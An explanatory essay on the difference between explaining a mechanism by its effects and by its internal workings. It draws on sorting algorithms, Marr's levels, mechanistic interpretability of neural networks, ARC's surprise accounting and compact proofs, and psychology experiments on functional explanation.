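# Explaining a Mechanism by Its Effects and by Its Internal Workings

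## What is the difference between explaining a mechanism by its effects and by its workings?

A mechanism is a system whose organised parts and their operations produce some behaviour. People explain mechanisms such as clocks, hearts, gearboxes and computer programs in two ways, by their effects and by their workings. "The heart pumps blood" explains the heart by its effect. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005), in *Explanation*, illustrate the second kind of explanation by describing how the heart's chambers contract and relax, its valves stop the blood from running back, and precise timing turns these separate operations into a flow. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have each made this distinction in their own terms, and researchers who study artificial neural networks, the technology behind current AI systems, now make it too.

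### Two ways to sort four numbers

A program that sorts numbers illustrates the difference clearly because every part of it can be inspected. When a user types in 7, 3, 9, 2, the program returns 2, 3, 7, 9. "It returns the list in ascending order" explains the program by its effects, because it says what the program does without saying how. A mechanism's effects are what an observer can see the mechanism, or one part of it, do to things outside itself.

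A strict programmer will turn that sentence into a specification, which defines the output a system must give for each input but not the method. For sorting, the output b₁, b₂, …, bₙ must satisfy b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ and contain exactly the numbers that went in. Without the second condition, a program that always printed 1, 2, 3, 4 would pass.

Many programs meet this specification. One is insertion sort, which works the way many card players arrange a hand. It keeps a sorted stretch at the left and inserts one new number at a time, comparing it with the sorted numbers from right to left. The stretch starts as just 7. The next number, 3, is smaller than 7 and goes in front of it, giving 3, 7. The 9 is larger than 7, so it stays where it is, giving 3, 7, 9. Finally, the program compares 2 with 9, 7 and 3 before putting it in front of them all, which brings the total to five comparisons.

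Merge sort instead splits the list in half, and the halves in half, until every piece is a single number, and then joins the pieces in order. Joining 7 and 3 gives 3, 7, and joining 9 and 2 gives 2, 9. To join these two pairs, the program repeatedly compares their front numbers and moves the smaller one out. It compares 3 with 2 and moves 2, then 3 with 9 and moves 3, then 7 with 9 and moves 7, which leaves 9. Including the one comparison needed to make each pair, the total is again five.

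Each of these accounts is an explanation by workings. It names the parts, says what each one does, and shows how they combine to produce the effects. The outputs of the two programs are the same for every list of numbers. Their labour is not, as a count of comparisons shows:

| Input | Insertion sort | Merge sort |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 3, 9, 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 2, 3, 7, 9 | 3 | 4 |
| 9, 7, 3, 2 | 6 | 4 |

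The gap can be very large on longer lists. Insertion sort needs 499,500 comparisons to sort a thousand numbers that start in reverse order, while merge sort needs fewer than 9,000 for any list of that length.

The explanation by effects and the explanation by workings are both abstractions, meaning descriptions that deliberately leave out some facts about a system. The specification leaves out every step, while the description of insertion sort includes the steps but leaves out the programming language, the processor and the voltages on its wires.

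### The same line under other names

Computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can and cannot compute, has an exact version of the distinction, and Dantsin and Wolpert (2024), in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, apply it to one type of neural network. A property is extensional if it belongs to the function that a program computes, so that two programs with the same function either both have it or both lack it. Write φₘ for the function that program number m computes, and P for the set of programs with the property. Then P is extensional if, for every m and n,

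φₘ = φₙ ⟹ (m ∈ P ⟺ n ∈ P).

A property that depends on the program itself is intensional. Dantsin and Wolpert give running time as an example, and they give robustness against small changes of input as an example of an extensional property. "Returns an ascending list" is also extensional, but "makes six comparisons on 9, 7, 3, 2" is intensional because it is true of insertion sort and false of merge sort.

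This does not quite match the everyday distinction between effects and workings. Running time is a property of the algorithm, yet anyone with a stopwatch can measure it without opening the program, so it is an effect that carries information about the workings. Psychologists have long relied on such effects. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) points out that reaction times and patterns of error are standard evidence about how a mind solves a problem. The extensional properties are therefore only some of the effects, the ones that a complete table of inputs and outputs would show.

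Definitions can also be behavioural or mechanistic. A behavioural definition groups things by what an observer can see them do, and a mechanistic definition groups them by what goes on inside. Behaviourally, fire is the hot, glowing thing that cooks food and spreads to dry wood, a definition that worked well when nobody knew what fire was. Eighteenth-century chemists defined it mechanistically, but wrongly, as the escape of a substance called phlogiston from the burning material. The modern definition, rapid oxidation, is also mechanistic, and it allows predictions that the glow alone does not, such as which gases will put a fire out. A behavioural definition is easier to check and can be used without knowing the mechanism, but a correct mechanistic definition is more informative. Some terms in AI research have both kinds of definition, such as "induction head", a part of a language model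 that helps it continue a repeated sequence. Two people can then use the same term while making claims of very different strength.

The phlogiston case also shows that an explanation by workings can be false. Bechtel and Abrahamsen make the general point that someone who gives an incorrect account of a mechanism has still appealed to a mechanism, just not one that operates in nature.

### Marr's three levels

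In 1982 David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, proposed that understanding an information-processing system requires describing it at three levels. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a report on whether AI systems could be conscious, explains these levels using sorting. The computational level describes what the system does, such as putting a list of names in order. The algorithmic level describes how it does this, for example by bubble sort, merge sort or quick sort. The implementation level describes the physical thing that carries out the steps, such as a laptop or a person with a box of index cards. The name "computational" misleads many readers because that level leaves out the steps of the computation.

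Chandaria and colleagues also define precisely how the levels fit together. They start with every possible physical state of every device and group together those that run the same algorithm, which gives the algorithmic level. They then group together the algorithms that compute the same function, which gives the computational level. Each step maps many things onto one, so the algorithm determines the function, but not the reverse.

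The number of levels need not be three. Marr (1976) listed four in an earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, with separate levels for the commitment of an algorithm to particular mechanisms and for the hardware that realises them. Chandaria and colleagues use five. All these schemes order the levels from coarse to fine.

In Marr's scheme, the workings make up the algorithmic and implementation levels. The effects are only part of the computational level, which also covers why a system computes this function and no other. Ku and colleagues retell Marr's example of a cash register, which does arithmetic because arithmetic fits what people expect of shopping, for instance that the order of the items at the till doesn't change the total. This reason concerns what the register is for, which is separate from what it does.

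### What a thing does, what it is for, and why it exists

"Explaining something by its effects" can refer to any of these, and the heart shows how they differ. Pumping blood and making a thumping sound are both things a heart does, but only pumping is what it is for. Pumping also helps explain why hearts exist, since animals whose hearts pumped well lived to have offspring, and the sound played no part in that.

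The three usually coincide, so people switch between them without noticing, but they can differ when there is a fault or an accident. A sorting program with a bug is still for sorting, even though it returns a list in the wrong order. A stone that happened to land on a pile of papers holds them down, but nobody put it there for that, and the stone would exist without the papers.

Psychologists and philosophers call explaining a thing by its function or goal "functional explanation". Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, who have tried to define exactly what counts as a mechanistic explanation of a neural network, use the word "telic" for explanations by purpose, aim or function. They also use the heart as their example in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025). Purposes can be useful even where nobody intended anything. For example,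 the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" means predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires.

Explaining a system by its origin can help predict its behavior. Ku and colleagues describe a case from work by McCoy and others on language models. Developers shape such a model by having it repeatedly predict the next piece of a text and keeping the changes that improve its predictions. From this alone, one would expect a model to do better when the right answer is a common string of words than when it is a rare one, even on tasks where that should make no difference. GPT-4, a model released in 2023, fit this prediction. When asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. The prediction required no knowledge of GPT-4's internal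 parts, but it also didn't explain the steps by which the model counted.

Below, "effects" means what a thing does, unless purpose or origin comes up by name.

### Every part has effects of its own

A gearbox that halves the speed of a shaft can be explained by its workings. A gear with 20 teeth on the incoming shaft meshes with a gear with 40 teeth on the outgoing shaft, so a full turn of the small gear turns the large one halfway. This explanation describes the small gear only by what it does, which is turn and push the large one. It doesn't explain why the teeth push instead of bending, which depends on the properties of the steel.

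Programs have the same structure. The merge sort step "join two sorted pieces" is, by itself, a specification. The step works by comparing the numbers at the front of each piece, and that comparison can in turn be explained by the computer's logic gates.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen observe that many components of a mechanism are themselves mechanisms, which scientists can explain in turn. They add that the lower-level explanation does not replace the higher-level one, because it explains something else. The chemistry of steel explains why the gear teeth hold, but not why the shaft turns at half speed, since plastic gears with the same number of teeth would turn it at the same speed.

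Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to neural networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They argue that no single level of description is uniquely "mechanistic". They call the opposition between mechanistic and behavioural approaches "at best, misleading", partly because researchers often find out what an internal part does by changing it and watching the system's behaviour. They are right about methods, but the two kinds of explanation still differ. Once it is clear which mechanism is under discussion, we can tell whether a sentence explains how its parts produce the behaviour. "The gearbox halves the speed" gives the behaviour without explaining how the parts produce it. The argument does rule out calling an account "mechanistic" without saying which mechanism it describes.

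### The parts of a neural network

An artificial neural network consists of simple units that do arithmetic. A typical unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes on the result, often after replacing a negative result with zero. The weights stay the same from one network input to the next. The numbers that the units produce for a given input are called activations.

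A network small enough to write out in full can sort two numbers, a and b. It has one internal unit, h, and two outputs:

h = max(0, a − b)
smaller = a − h
larger = b + h

For 7 and 3, h is 4 and the outputs are 3 and 7. For 3 and 7, h is 0 and the numbers pass through unchanged.

The weights of this network are all 1 or −1, so anyone can pick them by hand. Large networks have billions of weights, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes, and an automatic procedure called training tunes them on large sets of data. Training usually starts from random weights. It then measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats these two steps a very large number of times. The engineers choose the data and the measure of error, but they do not write the steps that the finished network will follow, and they typically do not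 know those steps when training ends. Perhaps nobody has ever had the workings of a trained network in mind, as a programmer at some point did for ordinary software.

Researchers who look for the workings of such networks call their field mechanistic interpretability. They use "feature" to mean a pattern in a network's internal activity that they treat as standing for something. In the small network, h is a feature that stands for the amount by which the first number exceeds the second. Units in large networks rarely match features so neatly, and one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) explain in *Unboxing the Black Box* that researchers therefore define a feature formally as a direction in the space of activations, which can involve many units at once. Williams and colleagues warn that some authors use "feature" for the internal pattern and others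 for the thing it stands for, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge.

A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define a circuit as a subgraph of the network, containing some of its units and connections, that is responsible for a given task.

Researchers can find out what a part contributes by watching it or by changing it. An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or an internal part, made to see what else changes. For example, when the inputs are 7 and 3, forcing h to zero makes the outputs 7 and 3, which is the wrong order. This shows that h matters, but it fits at least two accounts of what h does. h may carry the size of the difference, or it may only be a switch that means "swap". Setting h to 1 distinguishes the two. If h were a switch, it would still be on, and the outputs would be 3 and 7. The outputs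 are instead 6 and 4, numbers that were never in the list, so h carries a quantity.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the whole field should treat showing that a part is causally relevant and showing which role it plays as separate steps. The second step requires interventions designed to tell rival accounts apart. In large networks, even the effect of removing a part is hard to interpret. When researchers disable an attention head, a component of a language model that moves information between positions in the text, later components partly make up for the loss. The measured change therefore reflects both the loss of the head and the reaction of the rest of the network.

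### What makes an explanation of a network mechanistic

The field has no agreed answer, and according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), its members do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define mechanistic interpretability broadly, as studying the inner computations of networks and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a stricter definition, under which a mechanistic explanation must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

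A "model-level" explanation concerns the network itself rather than the larger system of prompts, tools and sampling methods that developers build around it. In a language model, the network turns a text into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). An "ontic" explanation refers to entities that really exist; a rule of thumb can predict a network's outputs well without doing so. A "falsifiable" explanation is one that evidence could show to be wrong.

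The key term is "causal-mechanistic", which describes an explanation that follows the process from input to output, step by step, with no unexplained gaps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast it with three other kinds of explanation. A statistical explanation shows that one thing changes the probability of another, as hot weather does with ice cream sales. A nomological explanation places a case under a general law. A telic explanation appeals to a purpose. By this definition, the account of GPT-4's counting errors is not mechanistic, however well it predicts, because it is based on what training rewards.

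The two authors also distinguish two ways an explanation can fit a network. It is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate stages also match the network's activations, layer by layer, over some range of inputs. For example, describing an insertion-sort program as merge sort is perfectly faithful behaviourally, because it gives the right output for every list. But it implies that a list starting as 7, 3, 9, 2 becomes 3, 7, 2, 9 before it is fully sorted, and no completed step of insertion sort leaves the list in that order. "Faithful" without qualification means that the explanation matches the process that actually produced the behaviour.

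The gearbox suggests that the condition of "no unexplained gaps" should not be taken literally. Any explanation of a causal chain describes some links only by what they do, so a literal reading would push every account of a network down to the transistors. Ayonrinde and Jaburi avoid this in practice because their test of faithfulness compares stages at the network's layers, which sets the level of detail the account needs. Williams and colleagues would expect other levels to suit other purposes, such as controlling a network's outputs or detecting deception.

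## Is a description of the effects really shorter than a description of the workings?

Specifying sorting takes one line, and explaining how merge sort works takes a paragraph. But word counts are a poor test, because they depend on the language and on what the reader already knows. Computer scientists measure length in bits instead. By that measure, a complete description of a mechanism's effects may be just as long as a description of its workings, but it never has to be much longer, because it can include the description of the workings.

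### The basic inequality

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical explanations of neural networks, defines a string's Kolmogorov complexity in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* as the length of the shortest program that outputs the string on a fixed universal computer. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them. A million coin flips almost always have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints them is much shorter than one that contains the whole string.

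Let p be a mechanism, here the text of a program, and let K(p) be its complexity. Let f be its behaviour, meaning the function from inputs to outputs, and let K(f) be the length of the shortest program that computes f. Anyone who has the shortest description of p can turn it into a description of f by adding one instruction: "Rebuild p from this description, then run it on whatever input arrives." The instruction has the same length, c bits, for every mechanism. Together the two pieces form a program that computes f, and the shortest program for f cannot be longer than that one. Therefore

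K(f) ≤ K(p) + c.

The size of c depends on the choice of universal computer. For a very small mechanism, c can outweigh everything else, so the inequality is informative only when the mechanism is large.

K(p) can exceed K(f) by any amount. For example, a sorting program might contain a million random bits that it never uses, which would push K(p) above a million or so and leave K(f) unchanged. But the shortest program that computes f, called p\*, has length K(f) by definition, and another fixed instruction, of c′ bits, is enough to print its text. So K(p\*) ≤ K(f) + c′, and for the simplest mechanism with a given behaviour, the effects and the workings are equally complex up to a constant. K(p) − K(f) measures how much more complicated a mechanism is than the simplest one that does the same job.

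### The same relation as an average

Kolmogorov complexity applies to a single object, and no program can calculate it for every string. Entropy is easier to work with. It is the average number of bits an ideal code uses to identify which of several possibilities occurred, given their probabilities.

Let M be a mechanism drawn at random and B its behaviour. We can identify the pair by naming the mechanism and then the behaviour, or the behaviour and then the mechanism, and both routes cost the same on average:

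H(M) + H(B|M) = H(B) + H(M|B)

H(B|M) stands for the bits that the behaviour still needs when we already know the mechanism. This is zero, because the workings fix the effects. That leaves

H(M) = H(B) + H(M|B).

Suppose a folder holds eight equally likely sorting programs, four that sort upwards and four that sort downwards. Identifying a program takes 3 bits. Describing its behaviour takes 1 of these, and the other 2 pick it out from the four programs that behave that way. In general, a description of the effects is shorter on average by exactly H(M|B), the average number of bits needed to identify the mechanism once the behaviour is known. This difference is zero only if every behaviour has a single mechanism.

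### Ten units and 3.7 billion settings

A small neural network shows how large H(M|B) can be and how little it can mean. The network has one input, x, and one hidden layer of 10 units. Each unit applies tanh, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1:

output = v₁ tanh(w₁x + b₁) + … + v₁₀ tanh(w₁₀x + b₁₀)

Putting the units in a different order leaves the output unchanged, since a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weight w, bias b and outgoing weight v together also leaves it unchanged, because, as *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of tanh Networks* (2026) explains, tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). For example, when x is 0, a unit with w = 2, b = 1 and v = 3 contributes 3 × tanh(1), or about 2.28. With all three signs reversed, it contributes −3 × tanh(−1), which is also about 2.28.

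Ten units can be arranged in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of signs. *Symmetry Breaking in Neuroevolution* (2011) gives the general count for a layer of N units as 2ᴺ × N!, so ten units have 3,715,891,200 weight settings with identical behaviour. If every order and sign is equally likely in the random starting weights, training is equally likely to end at any of these settings, and they contribute log₂(3,715,891,200) ≈ 31.8 bits to H(M|B). The network has 30 weights and biases, which take up 960 bits at the usual 32 bits each, so about 3% of its description is not determined by its behaviour. With 1,000 units, the share is about 10%.

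This count is complete for networks without redundant units. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) shows that if two such networks, each with one hidden layer, compute the same function, they have the same number of units and differ only in order and signs. With redundant units, many more settings compute the same function. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) lists several kinds of redundant units, including groups of duplicates. For instance, two units with the same incoming weight and bias can split their combined outgoing weight in any proportion, so the equivalent settings form a continuous range instead of a finite list.

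All 3.7 billion settings describe the same computation with different labels, so the 31.8 bits needed to specify one of them only specify a choice of labels. Insertion sort and merge sort differ in substance, because they make different comparisons, but if we know that a program uses one of the two, we need only one bit to specify which. The number of bits needed to tell mechanisms apart therefore doesn't measure how differently they work.

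### When the rule is the shortest description

The inequality compares shortest descriptions, and the shortest description of the effects may be the mechanism itself. Rule 110, a very simple kind of computer, is a good example. It consists of a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. At every step each cell takes a new value that depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours:

| Left, self, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
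|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row, 01101110, is the entire rule, and it takes 8 bits. Read as a binary number it is 110, so the rule is called Rule 110. Starting from a single 1 among zeros, the rule produces 1, 11, 111, 1101, 11111, 110001, 1110011, 11010111 and so on. Each row is one cell longer on the left than the row before. The first thousand rows contain 500,500 cells, and the only short way anyone knows to describe them is to state the rule and run it.

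Some rules of the same size have such a summary. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1. A single starting 1 produces a pattern of nested triangles, and a formula gives any row without computing the rows before it. After 1,024 steps, for example, the row contains two 1s, each 1,024 cells from the starting cell. Rule 110 probably has no comparable formula that covers every starting row. With a suitable starting row, it can carry out any computation that a computer can, so a general shortcut for its rows would also be a shortcut for predicting any program. A particular starting row may still have a simple summary that nobody has found.

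Rule 110 obeys the inequality because K(f) is the length of the shortest program that produces the effects, and a program that runs the rule is one of the candidates. An explanation by effects is more restricted, because it must leave out how the mechanism works. Let E(f) be the length of the shortest complete description that leaves this out. Excluding some descriptions cannot make the shortest one shorter, so E(f) ≥ K(f), and K(p) puts no upper limit on E(f). The proof therefore does not imply that E(f) is smaller than K(p), as the everyday belief that effects are simpler than workings requires.

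The shortest description of a trained network may describe how it was trained, rather than its effects or its workings. ARC uses the example of AlphaZero, which learned to play games by playing against itself, without human examples. In principle, a short program containing the rules of the games and the learning algorithm, together with the random numbers used in training, determines every weight. This description is extremely compact, but producing the network from it means repeating all of the training. Because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, ARC suggests that a useful account of such a network's structure might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

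### Shorter because it leaves things out

Everyday explanations by effects are short mostly because they are incomplete. "The heart pumps blood" leaves out the rate and pressure of the pumping, and the sound and heat the heart produces. A sorting program's specification defines the correct output for every list, but leaves out the program's running time and memory use.

A function with eight true-or-false inputs and one true-or-false output shows how much shorter an incomplete description can be. The inputs have 256 combinations, so the complete table of outputs takes 256 bits. The statement "the output is TRUE whenever the first input is TRUE" gives 128 of the table's entries. It leaves the other 128 open, so 2¹²⁸ functions fit it. A person who cares only about cases where the first input is TRUE needs nothing more than this statement.

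A good summary can leave out detail even when that detail makes up most of the object. ARC points out that a random string has nearly the highest possible complexity, yet "it's random" covers everything important about it. The formal version of this idea is sophistication, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that picks out a set of strings in which the given string looks like a random member. Identifying the string within that set takes about log₂ of the set's size in additional bits, which a summary can omit.

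Workings can be summarised in the same way. "It sorts by comparing numbers two at a time" is as short as the specification, and it describes how the program works, though not in enough detail to tell insertion sort from merge sort. Comparing the one-line specification with a full account of merge sort is unfair because the specification omits much more. A fair comparison fixes which facts both descriptions must include. If they must include the number of comparisons the program makes for every list, for example, the specification becomes considerably longer.

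Which facts to keep depends on what the explanation is for. According to a commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, ARC plans to score explanations by weighting each thing by how important it is to explain, rather than drawing a sharp line between what an explanation must cover and what it may skip. A score based on length alone would favour whichever explanation contained the least, so a sensible score also has to penalise an explanation for what it fails to account for.

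### Surprise accounting

In 2024 ARC proposed a score that does this. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* adds up two costs, both in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation is the number of its details that had to turn out a particular way but could have turned out differently. The surprise given the explanation is how unlikely the behaviour still is for someone who accepts the explanation.

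ARC works through an example with a circuit of 15 logic gates. Eight inputs feed two halves of seven gates each, and a final OR gate joins the halves. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. Four successive explanations score as follows:

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
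| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, how the NOT gates in the two halves match up | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, an OR in one half wherever the other has an AND | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs is like a coin that happened to land on TRUE. An OR gate outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, so noticing that the final gate is an OR cuts the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(1/0.75) bits. The pattern of NOT gates makes the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance, which raises the probability of TRUE to 0.78125. Including this pattern also makes the explanation 15 bits longer, so the total hardly falls. Matching the AND and OR gates completes the explanation by showing that the bottom half is the exact negation of the top half. One half is therefore always TRUE, so the final OR gate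 always outputs TRUE.

"Always outputs TRUE" is a very short description of the circuit's effects, and plain description length would rank it above any account of the gates. Surprise accounting treats it as the thing to be explained, and counts all 256 bits as surprise until someone examines the gates. The method measures how much of a behaviour still looks like coincidence, not how briefly the behaviour can be stated. If a network has memorised facts, ARC accepts even a lookup table as a good enough explanation, as long as no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

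The scores depend on what an observer expected beforehand. Counting the final OR gate as 1 bit assumes that AND and OR were equally likely. For a large trained network, there is no agreed list of the alternatives for each detail, so two careful people could reach different totals.

### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured explanations by how much they shorten a proof. They trained 151 small networks, each from a different random start, to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were transformers, the type behind current language models, each with a single attention head. On average, they answered correctly for 99.92% of inputs.

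The researchers then worked out the method the networks had learned. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is one less, so the largest number usually gets most of the weight. The head then copies the number with the most weight to the output.

A proof in this study is a calculation on a network's weights whose result provably never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The team built 102 strategies for such proofs and compared the work each one took with the accuracy it could guarantee. The main types came out like this, averaged over the 151 networks:

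| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The brute-force proof ignores the network's internal workings and runs it on all 64⁴ inputs, almost 17 million of them. The cubic proof uses the network's structure to show that it is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers. This takes about four million times fewer operations and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. In the sub-cubic proofs, the team also used what it learned about the attention head to assume the worst case for many small numbers at once instead of checking each case.

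A proof's "unexplained dimensions" are the free values it leaves to be filled in by observation. A brute-force proof has around a billion of them, the network's 64 output scores for each of the 17 million inputs. Shorter proofs generally left fewer such values, which Gross and colleagues take as suggestive evidence that a short proof requires understanding. Some proofs replaced the attention calculation with a simplified version. Their guarantees were tighter for the networks that this version matched more faithfully, even though the proofs were equally long.

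Contrary to the everyday impression, a complete record of the effects gave the longest proof. The cubic proof, which relied on the workings, was far shorter and still guaranteed 95%. The sentence "It returns the largest number" is shorter than any of these proofs, but it is a specification, and somebody still has to show that the network meets it.

The evidence comes from tiny networks on an artificial task, and the team learned nothing fundamentally new about the networks from the proofs. The method also ran into a problem with small errors, because each simplification of a network leaves a small remainder that looks like noise. Unless the researchers can show otherwise, they have to assume in a proof that these remainders combine in the worst possible way. After a few steps, the worst case can be so bad that the proof guarantees nothing, even when the actual errors are tiny.

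For this reason ARC, which funded the work, considers proofs unworkable for large networks. It prefers explanations based on the assumption that there is no hidden pattern until someone points one out, much as people expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros without being able to prove it. For the same networks, ARC's explanation of this kind gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. Unlike a proof, such an estimate can turn out to be wrong when someone finds another pattern.

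### What happened to the two scores

Researchers continued to use compact proofs to test explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them for scoring accuracy and simplicity together, and notes that any useful guarantee generally requires a step-by-step, causal-mechanistic explanation. In the same year, Wu and others applied compact proofs to networks that had learned operations from group theory, a branch of algebra. A more detailed explanation gave a tighter guarantee for a proof of the same length, according to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026).

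*Interactions between crosscoder features* sets out a recipe for turning any crosscoder into a proof, so that people don't have to write a new proof by hand for every network. A crosscoder is a tool that describes the activity in many layers of a network at once as a combination of a few features. The recipe works in principle, but for a language model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories, it gave a meaningful guarantee only within single layers, not for the whole model.

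Much of the difficulty comes from interactions between features, which can make a short list of features a poor summary of a network's workings. If each feature acted alone, a list of features and their effects would be a complete description. When features combine inside a unit, the description must also cover the combinations, and their number can grow exponentially. In the standard crosscoder, the strongest feature at a unit accounted for only 30% of the unit's total activity on average. Keeping only that feature at each unit preserved 10% of the performance that the full set of features recovered. Crosscoders trained with a penalty on interactions did much better, and one of them preserved 63%.

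ARC moved away from brevity as its main test, and its *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets a new one. Given a network's weights and an explanation of its structure, a method should estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs for the same amount of time. The explanation may be about as large as the network, and humans don't need to be able to read it.

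Knowing the structure helps most with rare events. Suppose a network raises an alarm only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing one alarm would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs. Someone who knows the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, using about three million inputs in total, and multiply the results.

In 2026 ARC met its new standard for one type of network. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple layered network from its weights, without running the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions were more accurate than random sampling for the same number of operations, and in some cases needed less than a hundredth as many operations to reach the same accuracy. ARC has since opened a public contest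 to improve these algorithms.

The networks in those tests were untrained, with random weights. For trained networks, ARC expects the algorithm to need extra information about the structure that training added. One candidate is a compressed description of the weights, although ARC doubts that this idea works in the form it first proposed.

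## Why do explanations by effects feel simpler to people?

Everyday explanations by effects are short mostly because they leave things out, but people may also find them simpler for other reasons. Psychologists have looked for these reasons mainly by comparing functional explanations, which describe what a thing is for, with mechanistic explanations, which describe its parts and processes. Their experiments measure three things that are easy to confuse. An explanation is simple if it takes little effort to learn and remember. It is satisfying if people rate it highly after reading it. It is quick to accept if people judge it true when they have no time to think. A reader can find a long account of a jet engine satisfying even though it isn't simple, and a hurried reader can accept a statement that she would reject with more time to think.

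### Function before mechanism

McCarthy and Keil (2022), in *A Right Way to Explain?*, asked 160 American adults whether a teacher introducing a machine or a part of a living thing should start with what it is for or how it works. More than nine in ten chose what it is for. Another 320 adults each rated the order of information in a single explanation on a scale from 1 to 100. Explanations that began with the function scored about 18 points higher than those that began with the mechanism. Both versions included function and mechanism, so these ratings show that people expect the function to come first, not that they value it more.

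The preference for hearing about functions first may have little to do with functions themselves. A function relates a thing to its surroundings, while a mechanism involves its parts, so starting with the function usually also means starting with the whole. McCarthy and Keil tested this by asking about wholes and parts without mentioning function or mechanism. Three-quarters of 80 adults wanted to hear about the whole before a part. In another group of 80, slightly more than three-quarters wanted to hear about a part before one of its subparts. When people then had to choose between hearing first how the whole thing works or what one of its parts is for, they had no clear preference. When the choice was between how the whole works and what a subpart is for, fewer than one in five put the function first. At least some of the preference for functions therefore seems to be a preference for starting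 with the whole, although these later studies gave people only brief descriptions of the lessons, not the lessons themselves.

Teaching in the expected order, function before mechanism, doesn't seem to help. In *Strong but wrong*, McCarthy, Courtney and Keil (2024) gave each of 96 adults a lesson with the function first, a lesson with the mechanism first, or no lesson. The lessons covered unfamiliar things such as a fish's swim bladder and a laser welder. Everyone then answered three questions about function and three about mechanism, each with four options, so guessing would average 0.75 out of 3. People who had a lesson averaged 2.83 on the function questions and 2.16 on the mechanism questions. The group that learned the mechanism first did slightly better on the mechanism questions, but the order made no significant difference.

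The same scores are the most direct evidence that functions are simpler to learn. People without a lesson scored about the same on both kinds of question (1.06 and 1.09), so the function questions probably weren't just easier to guess. But the scores don't show why functions are easier to learn. A lesson about workings may contain more facts, and those facts depend on one another, so a learner who misses one step may not understand the next.

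In a further experiment, 80 adults learned only the function or only the mechanism. Both groups did better than chance on the kind of question they had not been taught to answer. The pictures that came with the lessons may have helped them fill in what the text left out. People expect a more one-sided result. In a separate survey of 60 adults, most thought that someone who knows how a thing works probably also knows what it is for, and that the reverse is less likely.

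### One explanation for many mechanisms

A functional explanation can also save effort later, because it suggests which other things will be similar. Lombrozo and Gwynne (2014), in *Explanation and inference*, told 252 adults about invented plants, animals and artefacts. One was the narp, a plant with a speckled pattern. A gene called XP2 causes the pattern, which attracts butterflies that help with pollination. They then asked why narps have a speckled pattern. Across all the invented things, 193 people mentioned a function and 91 mentioned a mechanism, with some mentioning both.

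Every participant had just read both facts, each about a sentence long, so the difference is hard to attribute to length or missing knowledge. The wording of the question may explain some of it, because people often ask "why" to learn a purpose. A participant who understood the question that way would naturally answer with a function.

The participants next judged whether other plants would share further details of the narp's pattern, such as how dense it was. One plant had the same gene as the narp, but its pattern served as camouflage. Another had a different gene, but its pattern also attracted butterflies. On a nine-point scale, people who had given a functional explanation rated things with the same function about 0.9 points higher than other people did. Giving a mechanistic explanation did not significantly raise ratings of things with the same mechanism.

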